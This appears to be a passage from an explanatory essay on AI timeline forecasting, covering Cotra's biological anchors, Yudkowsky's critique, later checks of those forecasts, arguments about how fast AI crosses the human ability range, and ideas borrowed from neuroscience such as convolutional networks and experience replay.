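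Cotra then gave each anchor a probability, for a total of 90%, and left 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years, up to a limit. She also forecast the price of computing and how much developers would spend on their largest training run. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the total probability of the requirements that developers can meet by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this chance was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

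A simplified example shows how the growth rate produces a date. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ with the methods of 2020, a trillion times as many. If the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor g each year, the gap closes in

12 / log₁₀(g) years

With g = 3.6, this takes about 22 years, giving a date of 2042. Cotra's median is later partly because she expected some of the growth to slow down.

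### Do brains and machines use computation alike?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky (2021) objects to using comparisons with the brain to predict when AGI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and neurons use energy so differently that we can't predict a date from the comparison. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice because we know less about how either turns computation into thought.

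In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. The more people know, the less computing power they generally need, so even a perfect count of the brain's operations wouldn't tell us when people will have enough.

He also expected the anchors to overestimate how much computation would be needed. Repeating evolution is a way to create a mind without understanding minds, so people will probably find a method that needs less computation before they have enough computing power to do it. When they switched from searching blindly through programs to adjusting a network's weights step by step, the computation required fell enormously. He expected more changes of this kind, and didn't think they could be represented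 by a steady halving of the required computation every two or three years.

One reply is that the forecast doesn't need the brain and the machine to work alike. Cotra argued in her report that once an expensive route becomes affordable, someone will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. The anchors would then give a rough latest date. Yudkowsky answered that this holds only if the expensive route would work, and he suspected that enlarging the networks of 2021 wouldn't produce human-level intelligence at any affordable size.

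The comparison with watts is also less damaging than it looks. Under Bartha's test, an analogy needs a connection between the shared feature and the inferred one. Computation meets this test at least partly, because networks of the same type improve in a fairly regular way when developers train them with more of it. This regularity shows how fast a network improves, but not how much computation it needs to match human ability. To estimate that, Cotra had to rely on the brain, the step Yudkowsky distrusts most.

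Yudkowsky added that forecasters tend to place AI about thirty years ahead, whatever their method, and that Cotra's median fit this pattern. Defenders of her report replied that "a few decades" may have been a good answer for most of the time forecasters have been giving it. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 will look better than the common assumption that AGI wasn't coming at all.

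### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec predicted hardware well. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second by 2002, years before he expected to need them. A writer for the Foresight Institute had predicted $1,000 machines on Moravec's scale for about 2020. In 2009 he found that graphics cards had already made machines that powerful affordable for hobbyists. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card from 2025 with a list price of $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so Moravec's price was off by only a factor of two. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was less accurate. In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, but computers at that price fell far short.

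But human-level AI didn't arrive with the hardware. Supercomputers had the power Moravec thought necessary for about twenty years before LLMs became widely useful. He had left out the cost of training, as most people would have done in 1988, when programmers still wrote most AI by hand. Training GPT-3 on a machine with the power he gave the brain in 1998 would have taken

10²³ operations / 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁹ seconds

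or about 32 years, and GPT-3 was far from human-level.

It is too early to judge Cotra's dates, because even her 10% date is five years away, but we can check her assumptions. The blogger Scott Alexander does this in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing. She was badly wrong about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They actually became about 200% more efficient, so each year developers needed only a third as much computation as the year before to get the same result. Overall, the effective computation behind the largest models grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected.

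Putting 10.7 into the simplified example closes the gap in about 12 years instead of 22, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Crox made the same correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this agrees with current expectations. The agreement is only weak support, because the same models and data have influenced many of the people with those expectations.

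Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image network from 2012. That amount halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected progress towards transformative AI to be slower than progress on a narrow test. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Using the unadjusted rate would have moved the date in the simplified example only from 2042 to about 2038.

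Two critics had pointed out the weakness in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the complicated model rested on a few rough guesses, including this one. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of a range.

The estimate of the brain's computation affected the forecast date less than one might expect. Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, but developers would cross it in about seven years if computing power grew 3.6 times a year, and in less than four if it grew 10.7 times a year. When growth is this fast, an error in the growth rate can matter more than a much larger error about the brain. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changed the result. The model's success with spending and chip prices is therefore evidence about economic trends, but it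 provides little evidence about whether AI needs as much computation as a brain.

Later models provide some direct evidence on the anchors. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the simple figure for a human lifetime. GPT-4 wasn't AGI, so the lifetime figure was too low for the methods of the time, as Cotra had assumed. On the other hand, AI may have become good at mathematics and programming before it reached the size of a brain, though the leading companies don't publish the size of their models. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that Cotra's report implied models comparable in size to the brain would probably appear in the next decade or so. Kimi K2, one of the largest openly available models of 2025, has about a trillion weights, or 1% of the number of connections in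 the brain.

Alexander also compares Cotra's trial lengths with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete. When he wrote in February 2026, METR's measurements showed AI completing tasks that take people hours and approaching tasks that take a day. He concludes that this rules out the anchor based on trials of seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's figure is how long a model must act before it is possible to tell whether a change made in training helped. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, and models that learned mostly this way can now work for hours. In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Models may therefore have learned more from short trials than Cotra's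 longer anchors allow, though reinforcement learning on longer tasks also contributed.

Yudkowsky's own guesses had mixed results. He suspected that the GPT design would improve little beyond what he expected of GPT-4. Later models went much further, but their developers also changed the training, so their success doesn't cleanly test his guess, which was about size alone. He didn't expect much from "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network works on each word. DeepSeek and other companies now use it in their best models. Yudkowsky had said that if it succeeded, it would illustrate his point that researchers find more efficient methods than forecasters assume.

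Alexander thinks no change of method since 2021 has been as radical as Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 would come to look late, and that knowledge was the hardest part to forecast. The large error in Cotra's model was its estimate of how fast people would learn to do more with the same computation.

### From dull to brilliant

Another argument from the brain, made by Yudkowsky, is that we exaggerate the difference between an average person and Albert Einstein. Their brains are nearly identical compared with the brain of a mouse, so he expects AI to take a long time to reach the level of an average person and then very little time to pass Einstein.

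Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, thinks this confuses a broken design with a simple one. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can drive at hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Someone who has just built their first car, which goes two miles an hour, shouldn't expect to match the fast ones soon. A mechanic can repair a broken rocket car in an afternoon because other people have already designed it, but the builder of the first car still has all the design work to do.

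She suggests that human brains may vary for a similar reason. Every generation has new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. People would therefore differ in intelligence whether or not it was easy to design a better brain. Grace also gives the more extreme example of a corpse, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became smarter than dead people long ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon become smarter than living people.

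Grace's reply removes a reason to expect AI to move quickly through the range of human ability, but it doesn't show that progress through that range must be slow. She therefore looked at how long it took in practice. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually for decades before AlphaGo.

Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and tried to reconcile it with her evidence in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He suggested that the brain may be so badly suited to chess that most people use only a tiny part of its power, like a child who builds a slow calculator inside a computer game because every other program on a powerful computer is locked. A few players might have found a way to use much more of it. But this wouldn't explain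 why self-driving cars seemed stuck at the time between the worst human drivers and the best, since driving relies on sight and movement, which brains evolved to handle. He also considered that AI might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its average falls within the human range. He thought this was true, but found it odd that the average landed there so often.

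The explanation he found most satisfying is that people are so far ahead of other animals that even small differences among people are large on any scale that includes mice. He tested this with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a human. The gap between chimpanzee and human is larger than the gap between mouse and chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). So the width of the human range depends on which scale we choose, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

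If Alexander is right, AI improving at a steady pace could take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution turned something like a chimpanzee into a human quite quickly, which suggests that intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

Since then, AI has crossed parts of the human range much faster. The table gives rough starting and finishing points.

| Ability | Starting point | Finishing point | Time |
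|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Worst human players | World champion, 1997 | About 50 years |
| Go | Beat an 11-year-old with an 11-stone head start, 1997 | Beat the champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | 19 years |
| Mathematics problems | Slightly below children aged 9 to 12, 2021 | Solved some open research problems, 2026 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Below 1%, March 2026 | 62.7% in the standard setup, September 2026 | 6 months |

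The rows aren't strictly comparable. The mathematics row mixes different tests, and solving some open problems doesn't make an AI better than every mathematician. AI companies also worked hard on ARC-AGI-3 once it was published. Still, the recent crossings are much closer to what Yudkowsky predicted than chess was.

They don't show that his reason was right. When resources grow faster, it takes less time to cross a range of the same width. Moravec reported that computers doubled in power about every two years after the Second World War. Fifty years at that rate is 25 doublings, or about 34 million times. At 10.7 times a year, effective computation grows by the same factor in a little over seven years. This comparison ignores the improvements in chess programs, and other abilities may cover a wider or narrower range than chess. But faster growth could explain much of the change without any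 assumption about how alike human brains are.

The apparent speed of AI progress also depends on the starting point, as Go shows. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but by March 2016 one had beaten Lee Sedol. AI seemed to cross the range of human skill in six months to someone who compared it only with professionals, but in nearly twenty years to someone who had followed Go programs since 1997.

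### Ideas borrowed from the brain

The brain has also been a source of methods for AI. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the earliest artificial units, which were simplified neurons, so every neural network draws on biology to some extent. Some later methods draw on it more specifically.

The best example is the convolutional network, which recognises images. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to a line at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Other cells respond to the same line anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network whose layers alternated between units modelled on these two types of cell. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet, the network behind Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress,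 used the same approach.

A convolutional network looks for a feature by applying one small set of weights to every part of the picture. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and a layer has 10,000 units. If each unit has its own connection to every pixel, the layer needs 100 million weights. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels and uses the same weights everywhere needs only 25. The small detectors resemble Hubel and Wiesel's cells, but engineers added the weight sharing. Each neuron has its own synapses, and the brain has no known way to keep the synapses of thousands of neurons identical.

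The origin of experience replay is less certain. A reinforcement-learning system that learns only from its latest move sees many similar situations in a row and may forget earlier ones. With replay, it stores what it did and what happened, then learns from a random sample of old and new experiences. In 2015 DeepMind used this method in a program that learned to play 49 Atari games. Without replay, the program's score in Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

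DeepMind's researchers compared experience replay to activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. But Long-Ji Lin had already published experience replay for AI in 1992, as a way to get more use out of each experience. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to adopt the method without being its original source.

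Ideas have also travelled from AI to neuroscience. In 1988 Richard Sutton published a learning algorithm that grew partly out of psychologists' work on how animals learn to expect rewards. It learns from the difference between its earlier prediction of reward and its updated one. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used this idea to explain existing recordings from monkeys, in which neurons that release dopamine fired in much the same pattern as that difference.

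Many of the advances behind LLMs owe little to studies of the brain. Backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each weight, applies a rule from calculus, and neuroscientists still debate whether the brain does anything similar. The graphics chips used to train LLMs became fast because people wanted better video games. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relies on attention, but only the name comes from psychology. Its designers wanted a network that, unlike a person listening to speech, could process all the words of a training text at once, because this makes good use of graphics chips.

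Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks for many image tasks. In 2020 another group at Google cut pictures into patches and gave them to a transformer, which had very little built-in information about how images are arranged. It did worse than a good convolutional network when trained on about a million pictures, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. The structure borrowed from the cat's brain was most useful when the network had fewer training pictures.
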